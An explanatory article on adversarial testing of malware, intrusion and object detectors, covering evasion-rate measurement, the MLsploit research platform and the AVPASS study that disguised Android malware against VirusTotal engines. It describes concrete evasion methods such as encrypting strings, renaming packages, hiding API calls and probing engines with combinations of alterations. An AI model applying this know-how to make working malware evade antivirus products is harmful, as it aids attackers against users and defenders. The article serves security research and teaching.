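# Adversarial testing of malware classifiers, intrusion detectors and object detectors: MLsploit and related tools

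## How a security classifier is tested with altered inputs

Adversarial testing of a security classifier means deliberately altering malicious inputs and counting how many the classifier then misses. The classifier may be part of an antivirus product, a company's network monitor or a camera system that recognises road signs. Each uses machine learning, in which a statistical model learns from labelled examples what an attack, or a stop sign, usually looks like. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misclassify it. Researchers have built several tools that produce such inputs in bulk, including MLsploit, a cloud platform that Georgia Tech and Intel released in 2019.

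Most early work on adversarial examples concerned image recognition. In their survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) argued that security was the more relevant field, since computer vision has few real adversaries, while ransomware developers earn nothing if an antivirus product stops their software. They said researchers had neglected security partly because image recognition was popular and partly because a complete attack on a security product is harder to carry out than an attack on an image classifier. This difficulty also makes the results harder to interpret.

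### From an input to a verdict

The model inside a malware classifier works on numbers, so software first converts each file into a fixed list of them. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), which presents a public dataset of 3.2 million files for training and comparing classifiers, describes a widely used format that turns each Windows program into 2,568 numbers. These cover fields of the program's header, the distribution of its byte values, 76 text patterns, details of its digital signature and any warnings that arise when software tries to parse it. Other designs are quite different. Drebin, a much-studied Android classifier, records whether an app contains components such as particular permissions and web addresses, and MalConv, a neural network, takes the raw bytes. The numerical description that the model receives belongs to the feature space, while the real objects it describes,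 such as programs, network packets and road signs, belong to the problem space.

An intrusion detector takes network traffic or a record of activity on a computer, typically summarised as counts, sizes and durations, and outputs a score or an alert. An object detector takes an image and outputs a box, a label and a confidence score for each object it locates. It can therefore fail on a stop sign in two ways, by missing it or by giving it the wrong label.

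The classifier reaches a verdict by comparing the score with a threshold. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, sets the threshold at zero, so a file counts as malicious only if it scores above zero. Lowering the threshold catches more malware and makes evasion harder, because the attacker has to bring the score down further, but it also raises the false positive rate, which is the share of benign inputs wrongly flagged as malicious. An alteration that lowers a file's score from 0.85 to 0.75 evades a classifier with a threshold of 0.8, but not the same classifier with a threshold of 0.7.

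Testers check these verdicts against labels that are set by convention. Joyce and colleagues based theirs on scans from VirusTotal, a website that runs about 70 antivirus products on each uploaded file. They called a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and benign if no product flagged it on a re-scan at least 30 days after its first submission. They discarded the files in between, so detection rates on such data describe the clear cases. They also collected a separate challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that every product had missed at first.

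Static analysis classifies a file by its contents, and dynamic analysis classifies it by what happens when it is run or opened, usually on an isolated test machine. Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, list byte sequences, instructions and the names of system functions among the usual static features. Their dynamic features include the calls a program actually makes, the files it edits, the processes it starts and its network traffic. An attacker can change the static features without affecting the dynamic ones by adding code that never runs. To mislead a dynamic detector, the altered program has to behave differently and still do its job. *Tarallo* (2025) tries to achieve this by inserting extra calls into the sequence a program makes.

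### What the attacker knows

An evasion attack alters an input to a model already in use, without changing the model or its training data. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data so that the model trained on it makes errors the attacker wants.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the features move the score fastest, then alter the input in that direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to learn by trial and error. Each input submitted to the model is one query.

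Researchers disagree on what "black-box" means. Rosenberg and colleagues reserve it for attackers who receive only the final label, and call an attacker who can read the score grey-box. Scano and colleagues call their attack black-box although it reads the score. An attacker with scores can estimate the gradient numerically by slightly raising and then lowering one feature and comparing the two scores. This takes two queries per feature, so one complete estimate for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 1,568 queries. An attacker with labels alone has much less information. Even the "zero knowledge" attacker defined in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) knows roughly what kind of features the target extracts, for instance that it uses only static analysis.

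An attacker can send fewer queries to the target by training a substitute model, called a surrogate, and preparing the altered inputs on it. How well those inputs work against the target depends on how closely the surrogate resembles it. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested ten attacks on malware detectors across 1,764 pairs of surrogate and target, varying the classifier, feature space and training period. It reports results for matched pairs separately from those for the whole set. A single success rate from a matched pair would not show how well an attack works when the surrogate and target differ.

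An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence under test. Pierazzi and colleagues assume that a fully informed attacker knows the defence, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A defence that stops only attacks devised before it existed may still fail against one designed to defeat it.

### Why a pixel is easier to change than a program

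Park and Yener contrast changing a pixel in an image with changing a byte in a program. Any pixel value from 0 to 255 gives a valid picture, slightly altered. A byte has the same range, so the same arithmetic could in principle perturb it, but a new value for one byte of a program's code may change a function's argument or produce an instruction that the processor cannot execute.

Gradient attacks on images also depend on small steps, such as a shift from brown to nearly brown, but many security features can't be changed in small steps. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a function call that writes a file. Replacing it with a call that reads a file or writes to the Windows registry is not a small change in any mathematical sense the attack could use, and it would probably break the program. Some program features are also harder to change than others, whereas all pixels are equally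 easy to change. For example, adding text at the end of a program is much easier than adding function calls. Network packets have to keep a valid structure. The attacker therefore needs a function-preserving change, one that leaves what the program or the traffic does intact.

Feature extraction also makes software harder to attack than images. For images, it is usually differentiable, so the gradient can pass back through the model to the individual pixels. For software, it is generally neither differentiable nor invertible, so an attacker can calculate feature values that the classifier would accept as benign and still not know how to build a program with those values. Pierazzi and colleagues discuss this difficulty, known as the inverse feature-mapping problem.

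Images lose part of their advantage in physical attacks because the attacker no longer controls the pixels directly. An attacker who prints a misleading stop sign controls the print, but distance, light and the camera determine how it appears in the image.

### The problem-space formulation

Before 2019 researchers in each domain had mostly worked out their own rules for a realistic attack. Pierazzi and colleagues put these into one formulation. Let *z* be the original object, say a malicious app, and let φ(*z*) = *x* be its features. A transformation turns one object into another, and **T** is a sequence of them applied one after the other. With a detector whose score *h* is positive for malware, the attacker looks for the sequence that makes

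*h*(φ(**T**(*z*)))

as small as possible, and succeeds if the result is below zero. (With more than two classes, the attacker minimises the highest score of any other class minus the score of the target class, which is negative exactly when the target class wins.) The sequence has to respect four limits:

- It may use only the available transformations. An attacker might be able to add components to a program, for example, but not remove any.
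- It must preserve behaviour. For every test in a chosen suite, **T**(*z*) has to give the same result as *z*.
- The altered object must be plausible, meaning that a person who inspects it would take it for a genuine member of its kind. This usually requires human judgement.
- It must resist preprocessing. If the defender compresses images, or strips unused code from programs before classifying them, the alteration has to survive.

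The definition relies on tests to check that behaviour is preserved, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. An altered program can therefore meet the condition and still behave differently in ways the tests don't cover, so a less thorough test suite makes the attacker's task easier. The preprocessing condition rules out some simple tricks. For example, one earlier attack added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, but Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a defender could detect and remove the unused permissions.

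Two theorems connect this search to the simpler one in feature space. An attack on real objects can exist only if some permitted change to the feature vector would mislead the classifier, but such a change does not guarantee an attack. Success is certain if the attacker can also alter the object to change any feature by any amount without affecting the others, which is nearly true of digital images. For programs, an evasion rate measured only on feature vectors may be far too high, because many of the vectors may correspond to no working program. A failed search in feature space proves safety only if the search was exhaustive, which it rarely is in practice.

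Most of the gap between the two spaces comes from what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Adding one function call to a program may also require adding valid parameters and importing the code it depends on, and each addition can change other features. The altered object then has the features *x* + δ + η, where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the change caused by side effects. These side effects follow no particular direction, so they can either help or hinder the attack.

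Scano and colleagues give a small example with a linear detector. Hiding one suspicious component, which carries a large weight in the score, has no net effect because it introduces another feature whose weight exactly cancels the gain. An alternative that looks less effective lowers the score by 0.5 and is the better choice. Network traffic poses the same problem because its features are correlated and constrain each other, as *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) explains.

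Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can predict side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues held that computing their exact impact beforehand is generally infeasible for software. Scano and colleagues answer that, for Drebin, simple text matching is enough to build a table of the features each change adds or removes, and that the attacker can then run an ordinary gradient method directly over the changes. Their result is convincing for Drebin, whose features are mostly names of things in the app, but it is weaker evidence about detectors whose features summarise the whole program. Where the table cannot be exact, Scano and colleagues try one change at a time instead.

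### Counting what gets through

The evasion rate is the share of initially detected malicious inputs that go undetected after alteration. In a hypothetical test, a classifier detects 950 of 1,000 malicious files. The tester alters those 950 and submits them again, and the classifier misses 190 of them, an evasion rate of 20%. It still detects the other 760, so detection falls from 95% to 76% of the 1,000 files.

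The same test supports several other headline figures. The last two rows below need an extra assumption, stated in each.

| Counted as a success | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 190 files that newly evade | 950 files detected at first | 20% |
| 190 files that newly evade | all 1,000 malicious files | 19% |
| 240 files undetected at the end, including the 50 missed from the start | all 1,000 malicious files | 24% |
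| 190 files that newly evade | 850 files, if 100 of the 950 could not be rebuilt and the tester drops them | 22.4% |
| 152 files that evade and still work, if alteration broke 38 of the 190 | 950 files detected at first | 16% |

The first three figures are close together for a strong classifier but not for a weak one. If the classifier had detected only 500 of the 1,000 files and 100 of those had then evaded detection, the three figures would be 20%, 10% and 60%.

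Published papers use several of these versions. *PhantomCall* (2026), an attack that alters a program's graph of function calls, divides by the number of malware samples originally detected. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) divides by the number of malware samples in the test set. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) divides by the number of files submitted to the classifier, which could match either of the others depending on what the tester submits. Results also depend on which attempts are excluded. The 100% that Pierazzi and colleagues reported for their Android attack leaves out apps on which the rebuilding software failed. Between 73.3% and 89.5% of attempts got past that stage, depending on the setting.

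A relative reduction can also sound larger than it is. Scano and colleagues report that their alterations cut detections on VirusTotal by roughly half, from an average of 27% of products flagging a file to 13%. As a control, they signed each app with a new certificate and left its code unchanged. This lowered the average to 22%, so re-signing alone was enough to produce about a third of the total drop.

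An evasion rate also depends on how many queries the attacker may make. AdvDroidZero, a 2023 black-box attack on Android detectors, evaded detection on average 11.3% of the time with 10 queries and 31.3% with 40 when Scano and colleagues ran it on apps from 2020 to 2022. An average query count can be misleading if it leaves out failed attempts. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* averages only the queries needed to find a successful alteration. If the 190 successes in the invented test took 20 queries each and the 760 failures each used up a budget of 100, the average reported this way would be 20. The attacker would have made 79,800 queries in all, or 420 for every file that evaded detection.

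The check on behaviour probably changes the figures most. Scano and colleagues tested 50 apps that AdvDroidZero had altered. Of these, 42 passed a check of the phone's logs for crashes and similar faults, but only 28 still made the same function calls as the originals. Against Drebin, on an older set of apps, the attack's raw success rate was 84%, or about 48% after correction for lost behaviour. The corrected figure is an estimate (the raw rate multiplied by the average share of working apps in a small sample), and it comes from the developers of a competing attack. Even so, sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

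A strict check can also wrongly count working malware as broken. *Tarallo* ran original and altered malware five times each in an isolated environment and found the behaviour preserved in 89% of cases. Some of the remaining differences may have come from programs that behave differently from run to run. *PhantomCall* separately reports the share of evasions that keep their behaviour, so readers can apply the correction themselves. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) skipped the check because all its generators are designed to make only function-preserving changes. Given what happened to AdvDroidZero, design alone seems weak evidence that the altered malware still works.

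The same work shows that results depend heavily on the target classifier. It scored its samples mainly against a classifier trained on the 2018 edition of EMBER, because earlier research had used it, but noted that this model is much easier to evade than modern classifiers and commercial products. None of the generators it tried appeared able to evade the advanced classifiers within reasonable limits of time and file size. A high evasion rate against the 2018 model is therefore little evidence that the same samples would evade stronger classifiers.

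Finally, a test has to report the false positive rate at the threshold it used, before and after any defence, because a classifier that flags every file has an evasion rate of zero but is useless. Real defences also raise false positives as they reduce evasion, though to a lesser degree. Pierazzi and colleagues cite monotonic classifiers, in which adding a feature can only raise the score, so an attacker gains nothing by padding malware with harmless material. In a 2018 study on Windows malware, these classifiers produced many false positives, and their detection rate fell by 13% on average.

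## MLsploit: a cloud platform for running attacks and defences

MLsploit is an open-source web platform for testing machine-learning models against adversarial examples. A user uploads samples, such as Android apps or images, runs published attacks and defences on them without writing code, and compares the results. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Intel built it because the code for each attack or defence usually has its own software requirements and input formats, which makes comparing them slow.

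### Origin and release

Georgia Tech announced in October 2016 that Intel had given $1.5 million to found a joint research centre, the Intel Science & Technology Center for Adversary-Resilient Security Analytics (ISTC-ARSA). Wenke Lee led the centre, and Taesoo Kim led the development of MLsploit. Lee said that attackers can find a model's blind spots and evade it if defenders leave it unchanged for a long time, but that retraining it often gives attackers more chances to poison the training data.

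The original plan for MLsploit covered both kinds of attack. The tool would automatically make malware resemble legitimate software and add noise to the malware's behaviour so that data collected from it would be misleading. For defence, it would use feature deletion, which prepares a model for missing features, and combine several classifiers into an ensemble. Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a security feature of Intel processors, would hide part of the process from attackers.

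The released platform differs from this plan. Its module descriptions mention ensembles and SGX, but not poisoning or feature deletion. An early list of ISTC-ARSA projects describes MLsploit as a framework for malware analysis, but the 2019 version also attacks and defends image classifiers.

The team first presented MLsploit publicly in 2019 at Black Hat Asia, a security conference in Singapore, in the Arsenal track for tool demonstrations. That June, Yagemann (2019), one of the developers, announced in *MLSploit Extended Abstract to Appear in KDD 2019* that KDD, a data-mining conference, had accepted the abstract for August. Yagemann had already reported on a private demonstration in May 2018, when the team aimed to release a standardised framework and dataset for comparing ideas.

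In the KDD paper *MLsploit*, Das, Li and colleagues do not mention a standard dataset and instead invite users to experiment on their own samples. This makes the platform more flexible but its results harder to compare, since two laboratories that test the same attack may get different results only because they used different malware.

MLsploit is intended for students, researchers and companies that want to test a new model before releasing it, according to Georgia Tech's July 2019 news article *MLsploit Tackles Machine Learning Security with a Cloud-based Platform*. Nilaksh Das, a doctoral student and one of the project's main investigators, said in the article that the goal was for MLsploit to become a collection of all the literature on adversarial machine learning.

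### One experiment from upload to result

Suppose a user wants to know whether compressing images before classification stops an attack on the classifier. The user uploads the images through the web page, then chooses two functions, one that attacks an image and one that compresses it. A function is a single operation, and a module is a package of related functions. Each function has parameters, such as the strength of the attack or the amount of compression.

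The documentation for the MLsploit REST API, the service that stores the platform's data, defines a task as a function with its chosen parameters and a pipeline as an ordered list of tasks. In this example the pipeline attacks each image and then compresses the result. When the user starts the pipeline, the system creates a run, which links the pipeline to the selected files. The system passes the files through the tasks in order and stores each task's output in a record called a job.

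The job keeps the output of every task, so the user can examine an image before and after compression. If the classifier labels the final image correctly, examining both versions helps show whether the attack never worked on that image or the compression undid it. The final label alone cannot distinguish these cases.

MLsploit's REST API, which other programs use by sending web requests, manages the records of users, files, pipelines and results. The web page gets its data from this API. Researchers can also send requests from a script, which is convenient for repeating a pipeline with 20 different attack strengths. A job scheduler starts the experiments on computers or virtual machines separate from the web page, and each module runs in its own container.

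To compare two compression levels, the user builds a second pipeline with only that parameter changed and runs it on the same files. The web page shows the new output alongside those from earlier runs. Das and colleagues call this real-time experimentation, but each run is a background job whose output appears when it finishes, which may take seconds or hours depending on the module and the number of samples.

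The platform makes outputs easy to compare, but the user still has to choose a fair measure. Its documented structure of files, tasks and jobs does not define the denominator of an evasion rate, set a detection threshold or check that altered malware still works. Each module's developer decides whether to add such checks. Das and colleagues present comparison across different kinds of input as one of the platform's contributions. Users can run Android and image experiments through the same interface, but a 20% success rate on images is hard to compare with a 20% rate on malware, where many of the altered files may no longer run.

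### What containers and the Python library save

MLsploit uses Docker, a widely used system for packaging a program in a container with the software it depends on, so that it runs the same way on different machines. If an attack needs an old version of a machine-learning library and a defence needs a new one, the two might conflict when installed side by side. In separate containers, each keeps its own version, and the platform only has to pass files from one to the other. The two modules can also use different programming languages.

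Containers can't supply a hardware feature that the computer lacks, which matters for the SGX module and for Barnum, a detector that reads execution records from Intel processors. They also don't make an attack's output suitable for every defence. For example, an image defence can't process an Android app.

The MLsploit library for Python handles the exchange between a module and the platform. It passes the module the name of the function the user has chosen and the locations of the input files and parameters. When the module finishes, the library registers its output files for upload, along with any tags. A tag is a named value attached to a file, such as a classifier's predicted label. Without the library, researchers would have to write this code again for each module.

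The library also helps researchers write the configuration file that describes a module to the platform, and checks it for errors. This file lists the module's functions, the parameters each one takes, the file types it expects and the tags it may add. Researchers still have to write the attack or defence itself, but they can start from an existing script and add a fairly small amount of code around it.

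Installation is a little more involved than the course material suggests. *Adversarial Machine Learning with MLsploit*, a set of slides by Das, Li and colleagues, presents it as a single step. The accompanying course page directs readers to three separate repositories, for the API, the web page and the software that executes experiments. According to the documentation, setting up the API alone involves building the container, creating an administrator, generating an access token, registering modules and starting the service. These steps are not difficult for a programmer, but they require someone to write commands before anyone can run experiments "without writing any code".

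### The modules

The project's descriptions list different modules. The KDD abstract has five: AVPASS, Barnum, ELF, PE and SHIELD. The later course page adds ShapeShifter and SGX but omits PE. The MLsploit project site lists eight modules, including all of these and one for network intrusion detection.

| Module | Works on | Role |
|---|---|---|
| AVPASS | Android apps | Attack: learns what antivirus products detect and alters apps to avoid it |
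| Barnum | Document readers | Defence: detects malicious documents |
| ELF | Linux programs | Both: trains detectors and alters malware to evade them |
| PE | Windows programs | Both: creates detectors and attacks them |
| SHIELD | Images | Both: runs attacks on image classifiers and defences against them |
| ShapeShifter | Stop signs | Attack: misleads an object detector |
| SGX | Models and users' inputs | Defence: hides them and makes the model harder to copy |
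| Network | Network traffic | Both: detects intrusions and evades detection |

"Both" has two meanings in this table. SHIELD includes defences designed specifically to counter adversarial examples. The published descriptions of ELF, PE and the network module mention detectors and ways to evade them, but no method for making the detectors more robust.

Barnum is a detector and does not create attacks. Das and colleagues list it among the modules as a defence against malicious documents. According to the abstract Yagemann posted for the Barnum paper, it learns a program's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Its test files included PDFs altered to evade it.

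The project's publication list includes a research paper or conference presentation for each of AVPASS, Barnum, SHIELD and ShapeShifter, but nothing devoted to the ELF, PE, SGX or network modules. The public evidence for those modules is mostly short descriptions of what the software does.

#### ELF: Linux malware

ELF (Executable and Linkable Format) is the standard format for programs on Linux. The course page on the MLsploit site describes a module that covers the whole experiment, from training a malware classifier to altering a malicious program to evade it. Users can choose from five learning methods. Nearest neighbour labels a file according to the most similar training examples. A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates the two classes by the widest margin. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. The other two are a neural network and a Gaussian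 process, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are.

The alteration hides calls to system or library functions by making them indirect. A direct call refers openly to the function in the program's code, so a static detector can read the reference and count it as a feature. With an indirect call, the program works out the function's address while it runs, so the detector may no longer see the reference even though the program still uses the same function. If the classifier has learned that this function is common in malware, hiding the reference lowers the program's malware score.

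This attack hides a suspicious feature, whereas many other evasion attacks add harmless ones. A monotonic classifier makes adding features useless but doesn't protect against hiding them, because hiding a feature can never raise the score and may lower it.

A dynamic detector could still observe the call when the program runs. A static detector might flag the code that computes the address, since legitimate programs may compute it differently. This side effect, of the kind Pierazzi and colleagues describe, could cancel the gain. Neither the KDD abstract nor the course page reports an evasion rate for the module, so it is unclear how well it works even against its own classifiers. The module looks most useful for teaching, because a student can train all five classifiers on the same files, apply the same alteration and see which relies most on function calls.

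Research on Linux malware has advanced since then, though it remains sparser than work on Windows. In 2026, Cyber Security News reported on a generator of adversarial Linux malware by Lukáš Hrdonka and Martin Jureček of the Czech Technical University in Prague. The generator chooses among 12 types of modification using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the most successful candidates. Hrdonka and Jureček reported an evasion rate of 67.74% against MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes, and an average drop of 0.50 in its confidence. The most successful changes added text typical of benign files. That result is consistent with MalConv reading the whole file, but it is little help in predicting how well hiding function calls would work against the classifiers in MLsploit.

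#### PE: Windows malware

PE stands for Portable Executable, the format of Windows programs. The module lets a user create and then attack models that detect Windows malware. Das and colleagues describe it in one line and report no results for it, and they do not specify its features, its learning methods or the changes it makes to files.

As with the ELF module, the user both trains the target and attacks it, so they can easily test how the choice of training data or learning method affects evasion. The results are much less informative about commercial antivirus products, which combine several detection methods and use far more training data.

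#### SGX: hidden models and random answers

Intel SGX sets aside an area of memory, called an enclave, that other software on the computer should not be able to read. The module loads a trained model in encrypted form and decrypts it only inside the enclave. Users can encrypt their inputs too. According to the course page, this protects privacy even if an attacker has compromised the user's machine. That protection depends on the enclave itself staying secure.

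Hiding the model rules out the simplest white-box attack, but black-box attacks remain possible because the model still answers queries.

The module's second protection, which addresses these queries, is to keep several classifiers in the enclave and select one at random to answer each user. The attacker then receives a mixture of answers from models with different decision boundaries and can't see which model produced which answer. According to the course page, ordinary users get precision close to the average of all the classifiers. If three classifiers had precision of 97%, 95% and 90%, the average would be 94%, three percentage points below the best one.

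Random selection probably makes attacks require more queries without stopping them. If the module makes a fresh choice for every query, an attacker can submit the same file 30 times and estimate how often the group of classifiers flags it, which averages out much of the randomness. Estimating the gradient for a small greyscale image takes 1,568 queries against a fixed model that reveals its scores, and would take 47,040 if the attacker repeated each query 30 times. That increase might deter some attackers or make them conspicuous.

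An attacker who needs only one success has an easier task, because they can resubmit the same file. If an altered file evades only one of the three classifiers, it has a one-in-three chance of getting through on each attempt and about a 70% chance of getting through at least once in three. The defender could prevent this by blocking a file after its first detection, or by always using the same classifier for the same file. The course page doesn't mention either defence or report how much the random choice slows an attacker down.

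The module has an educational purpose as well. Its developers built a website, SGX101, that guides newcomers through their first program using an enclave.

### How far "cloud" goes

Das and colleagues call MLsploit "cloud-based", which describes its design. "Cloud-scale" would mean that it can handle very large workloads, a claim that would need measurements to support it. The KDD abstract gives no throughput, no number of instances or users, and no speed comparison with another tool.

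The design should still help with a common workload, testing many samples against every combination of attack and defence. For example, a hypothetical experiment with 3 attack settings, 2 defences and 500 malicious samples requires 3 × 2 × 500 = 3,000 sample runs, which a user could organise as six pipelines with 500 files each. If each run takes 20 seconds, one instance needs 16 hours and 40 minutes, while six instances, one for each pipeline, need about 2 hours and 47 minutes. With the files split evenly among 30 instances, the time falls to about 33 minutes, ignoring the time to start containers and move files.

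Samples can be processed in parallel because none depends on the result for another. Adding instances doesn't speed up the work on a single sample, though, because its steps must run in order. The defence can only run after the attack finishes, and each query in a black-box attack often depends on the result of the previous one. If an attack makes 1,000 queries in sequence and each takes 2 seconds, that sample takes more than half an hour no matter how many instances are available.

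The 3,000 runs are not a complete test either. The user needs to run the 500 unaltered samples through both defences to find out which ones they detected before any alteration, and a set of benign samples to measure false positives. With 500 benign samples, these checks add 2,000 runs. Parallel instances make the checks more practical to include, which may be a greater benefit than finishing the original grid sooner.

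MLsploit's computing power depends on the hardware of whoever installs it. The API's recommended setup starts the service on the user's own computer, and readers of the course page are also asked to set up their own copy. A laboratory with many machines may be able to run large experiments, while a student with a laptop has the same interface but less computing power.

MLsploit's developers call it the "first user-friendly, cloud-based system" of its kind, and Georgia Tech's news article repeats the claim. The abstract does not compare the platform with earlier tools, and its three references are all to the team's own work. The claim covers only a web platform for interactive experiments, so it would remain true even if other researchers had already released software libraries containing many of the same attacks.

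### Use in teaching and research

The clearest evidence of MLsploit's use comes from teaching. The 2016 announcement included a promise to turn the centre's results into material for security and data-analysis courses. The later course introduces evasion and poisoning, then uses the platform's modules to demonstrate attacks and defences. The platform is well suited to teaching because students can change a parameter and see the effect without first getting several research programs to run.

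There is much less evidence that MLsploit has been used for research. The project's publication list contains two presentations of MLsploit and several papers on individual modules or related topics, but no evaluation of the platform itself. The team's later work concentrated on object detectors, one of the areas MLsploit covers. Georgia Tech reported that Chau's group had received a four-year, multimillion-dollar grant from DARPA, the US defence research agency, to make these detectors harder to deceive.

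## AVPASS: probing commercial Android antivirus products

AVPASS is a tool that alters malicious Android apps and submits them to antivirus products to work out what each product checks. Researchers at Georgia Tech built it in the Intel-funded centre that also produced MLsploit, which later included AVPASS as a module. Jung, Jeon and colleagues presented the results in *AVPASS* in July 2017 at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas.

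The AVPASS team's main targets were the 58 antivirus engines that scanned Android apps on VirusTotal. The team could see only the engines' verdicts, so they altered one property of an app at a time, resubmitted it and checked which verdicts changed. The final altered app had to keep its malicious behaviour, and the team wanted to query the engines without handing over the malware.

### What a detector might look at

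Jung and colleagues used the example of an app that steals text messages. One component intercepts each message and passes it to a second, which adds the phone's identification number and sends both to a server. A static detector could recognise this app in several ways:

- **Strings.** The server's address appears in the app as text, so an engine with a list of known malicious addresses can find it. If the app stores the text in encrypted form, the search finds nothing.
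- **Names.** Programmers name the packages, classes, methods and variables in their code. The phone runs the app equally well under other names, but a signature that includes the name of a known malicious package no longer matches.
- **Interface calls.** The app asks Android for the identification number through an application programming interface (API). A detector may look for particular calls, their order or their proportions. Extra calls disturb the order and proportions, while indirect calls hide the function's name.
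- **Data flow.** A detector may trace the number from the call that reads it to the call that sends it out. The trace breaks if the value takes a route that the analysis cannot follow.
- **Component interaction.** The link between the component that intercepts messages and the one that sends them may itself look suspicious. Dividing the work among more components changes that pattern.

The team first tested alterations on detectors whose methods they knew. One detector measured the proportions of calls between groups of functions. Adding up to 2,000 unused calls got 80% of the malware past it, and renaming packages got 95% past. Larger apps needed more added calls, because each call shifts their proportions less.

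Disguising the data flow worked for only 34% of the malware, partly because the method supported just two types of data. Hiding the names of API calls worked every time against the same kind of detector, because it left no suspicious starting point to trace. Changing the interactions between components also worked every time against a detector that relied on those interactions.

### The factorial experiment

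On VirusTotal, Jung and colleagues began by applying each alteration separately. They ranked the effects as follows.

| Effect on detection | What the team altered |
|---|---|
| Strong | Strings; package names; class and method names; names of API calls; embedded files that carry the malicious program |
| Medium | Variable names; unused API calls and benign classes; permissions |
| Weak | Added instructions; images and layout files |
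| None observed | Data flow; component interaction |

If an alteration has no effect, the engine may not use that feature, or the alteration may have failed to disguise it. In the earlier tests, changing component interaction defeated a detector that relied on it, so the lack of any effect on VirusTotal is fairly good evidence that the engines did not use component interaction. The evidence about data flow is weaker, because disguising it had worked only a third of the time.

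Testing features separately cannot show how they work together. For example, an engine may flag an app if either its strings or its API calls look suspicious. If both do, altering only one leaves the verdict unchanged, so neither appears to matter, although altering both would avoid detection.

A factorial experiment tests every combination of alterations. Jung and colleagues divided their alterations into seven groups by what they change: strings, variable names, package names, class names with added API calls, resources with embedded files, permissions, and the names of API calls. Each group is either applied or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 variants of every app. Testing 100 apps two ways would take 100 × 128 × 2 = 25,600 queries.

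Grouping kept the experiment manageable, since 12 separate alterations would have produced 4,096 variants per app. However, the results don't show the separate effects of alterations in the same group. For example, removing an embedded file had a strong effect when tested alone and changing images had a weak one, but the factorial experiment combined them into one factor.

The main effect of a factor is the average result when the factor is altered minus the average result when it is not, with both averages taken over all settings of the other factors. Here is an invented example with two factors.

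| Strings | API calls | Engines that flag the app |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 40 |
| Altered | Unaltered | 34 |
| Unaltered | Altered | 30 |
| Altered | Altered | 12 |

The main effect of altering the strings is (34 + 12)/2 − (40 + 30)/2 = 23 − 35 = −12, so it removes 12 detections on average. For API calls, the main effect is (30 + 12)/2 − (40 + 34)/2 = 21 − 37 = −16, or 16 fewer detections on average.

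The average combines two very different effects. Altering the strings removes only 6 detections when the API calls are intact but 18 when the calls are altered too, a dependence statisticians call an interaction between the factors. Testing the strings alone would have shown only the smaller effect.

With all seven groups, each main effect is the difference between the average result for 64 variants and the average for the other 64. The experiment needs many queries, but it uses them efficiently because each one contributes to all seven estimates.

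The variants did not have to be working apps, because removing a permission shows whether an engine takes it into account even if the malware then stops working. The final disguised app did have to work, so the team could not alter some of its permissions and other declarations.

The team then listed, for each engine, the combinations of alterations that let malware evade detection. One weak engine missed the malware after any single alteration on its list. A stronger one had a list of 18 combinations, most of which involved at least two alterations. Overall, the successful combinations made up about 30% of those possible.

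### Detections before and after

In July 2017 Jung and colleagues ran AVPASS on 2,000 malicious apps. An average of 38 of the 58 engines flagged each app before AVPASS altered it, and 3.42 did afterwards, a fall of 91%. These averages do not give an evasion rate, because they do not show how many apps escaped every engine or how many escaped any particular one.

An earlier experiment, in May 2017, compared two ways of disguising an app. Applying every alteration left an average of 8 detections out of 58, and applying only the inferred combinations left 10. The inferred combinations evaded detection almost as well with far fewer changes, which shows that the team had identified most of what the engines were responding to. The team ran experiments on 100 and on 130 apps that month, and it is unclear from the slides which sample this comparison used.

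The improvement from 8 detections in May to 3.42 in July is harder to interpret because the samples were different and the team appears to have improved its method of hiding API names in the meantime.

The conference abstract for *AVPASS* claims "almost zero detection" on more than 5,000 malicious apps and describes a planned demonstration in which altered malware would bypass all the antivirus products. But the slides give the average of 3.42 on 2,000 apps and state that the tool cannot bypass every engine. The slides' figure is better to use because it comes with a date, a sample size and a starting point.

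An average of 3.42 detections is also low enough to affect research datasets. Pierazzi and colleagues label an app malicious only if at least four VirusTotal engines flag it, and discard apps with one to three detections. A dataset built by that rule would probably leave out many apps disguised by AVPASS, so a classifier trained on it would not learn from them.

Jung and colleagues designed the alterations to preserve behaviour, but they do not report how many of the 2,000 altered apps still worked. In later tests of other Android attacks, many altered apps had lost some of their behaviour, so AVPASS may have disguised fewer working apps than the reported result suggests.

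### How much of this was machine learning

The study is weak evidence about machine learning, because Jung and colleagues concluded that the engines relied mainly on pattern matching and that half used only a file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Any change to a file changes its hash, so an engine that only compares hashes with a list of known malware will miss even a trivially altered copy.

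If the hash-only engines produced half of the 38 detections, for example, any change at all would have cut the average to 19. The specific alterations would then account for the fall from 19 to 3.42, which is still large but less than half the total drop.

Hash matching also makes the inferred rules less certain. Jung and colleagues found that most engines used all seven groups of features, but an engine that matched only hashes would appear to do the same, because altering any group changes the hash. The weak engine that a single alteration defeated may have been of this kind. Rebuilding each app without altering its features would have distinguished the two explanations, but the slides do not report such a control.

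When Scano and colleagues re-signed malware as a control in 2026, detections fell by about a fifth, much less than the half that hash matching might have accounted for in 2017. Engines may now depend less on exact matches, although the two studies used different malware and sets of engines. The effect also varied by malware family. Re-signing lowered one family's detections only from 22 to 21 of 70 engines, while the full attack lowered them to 15.

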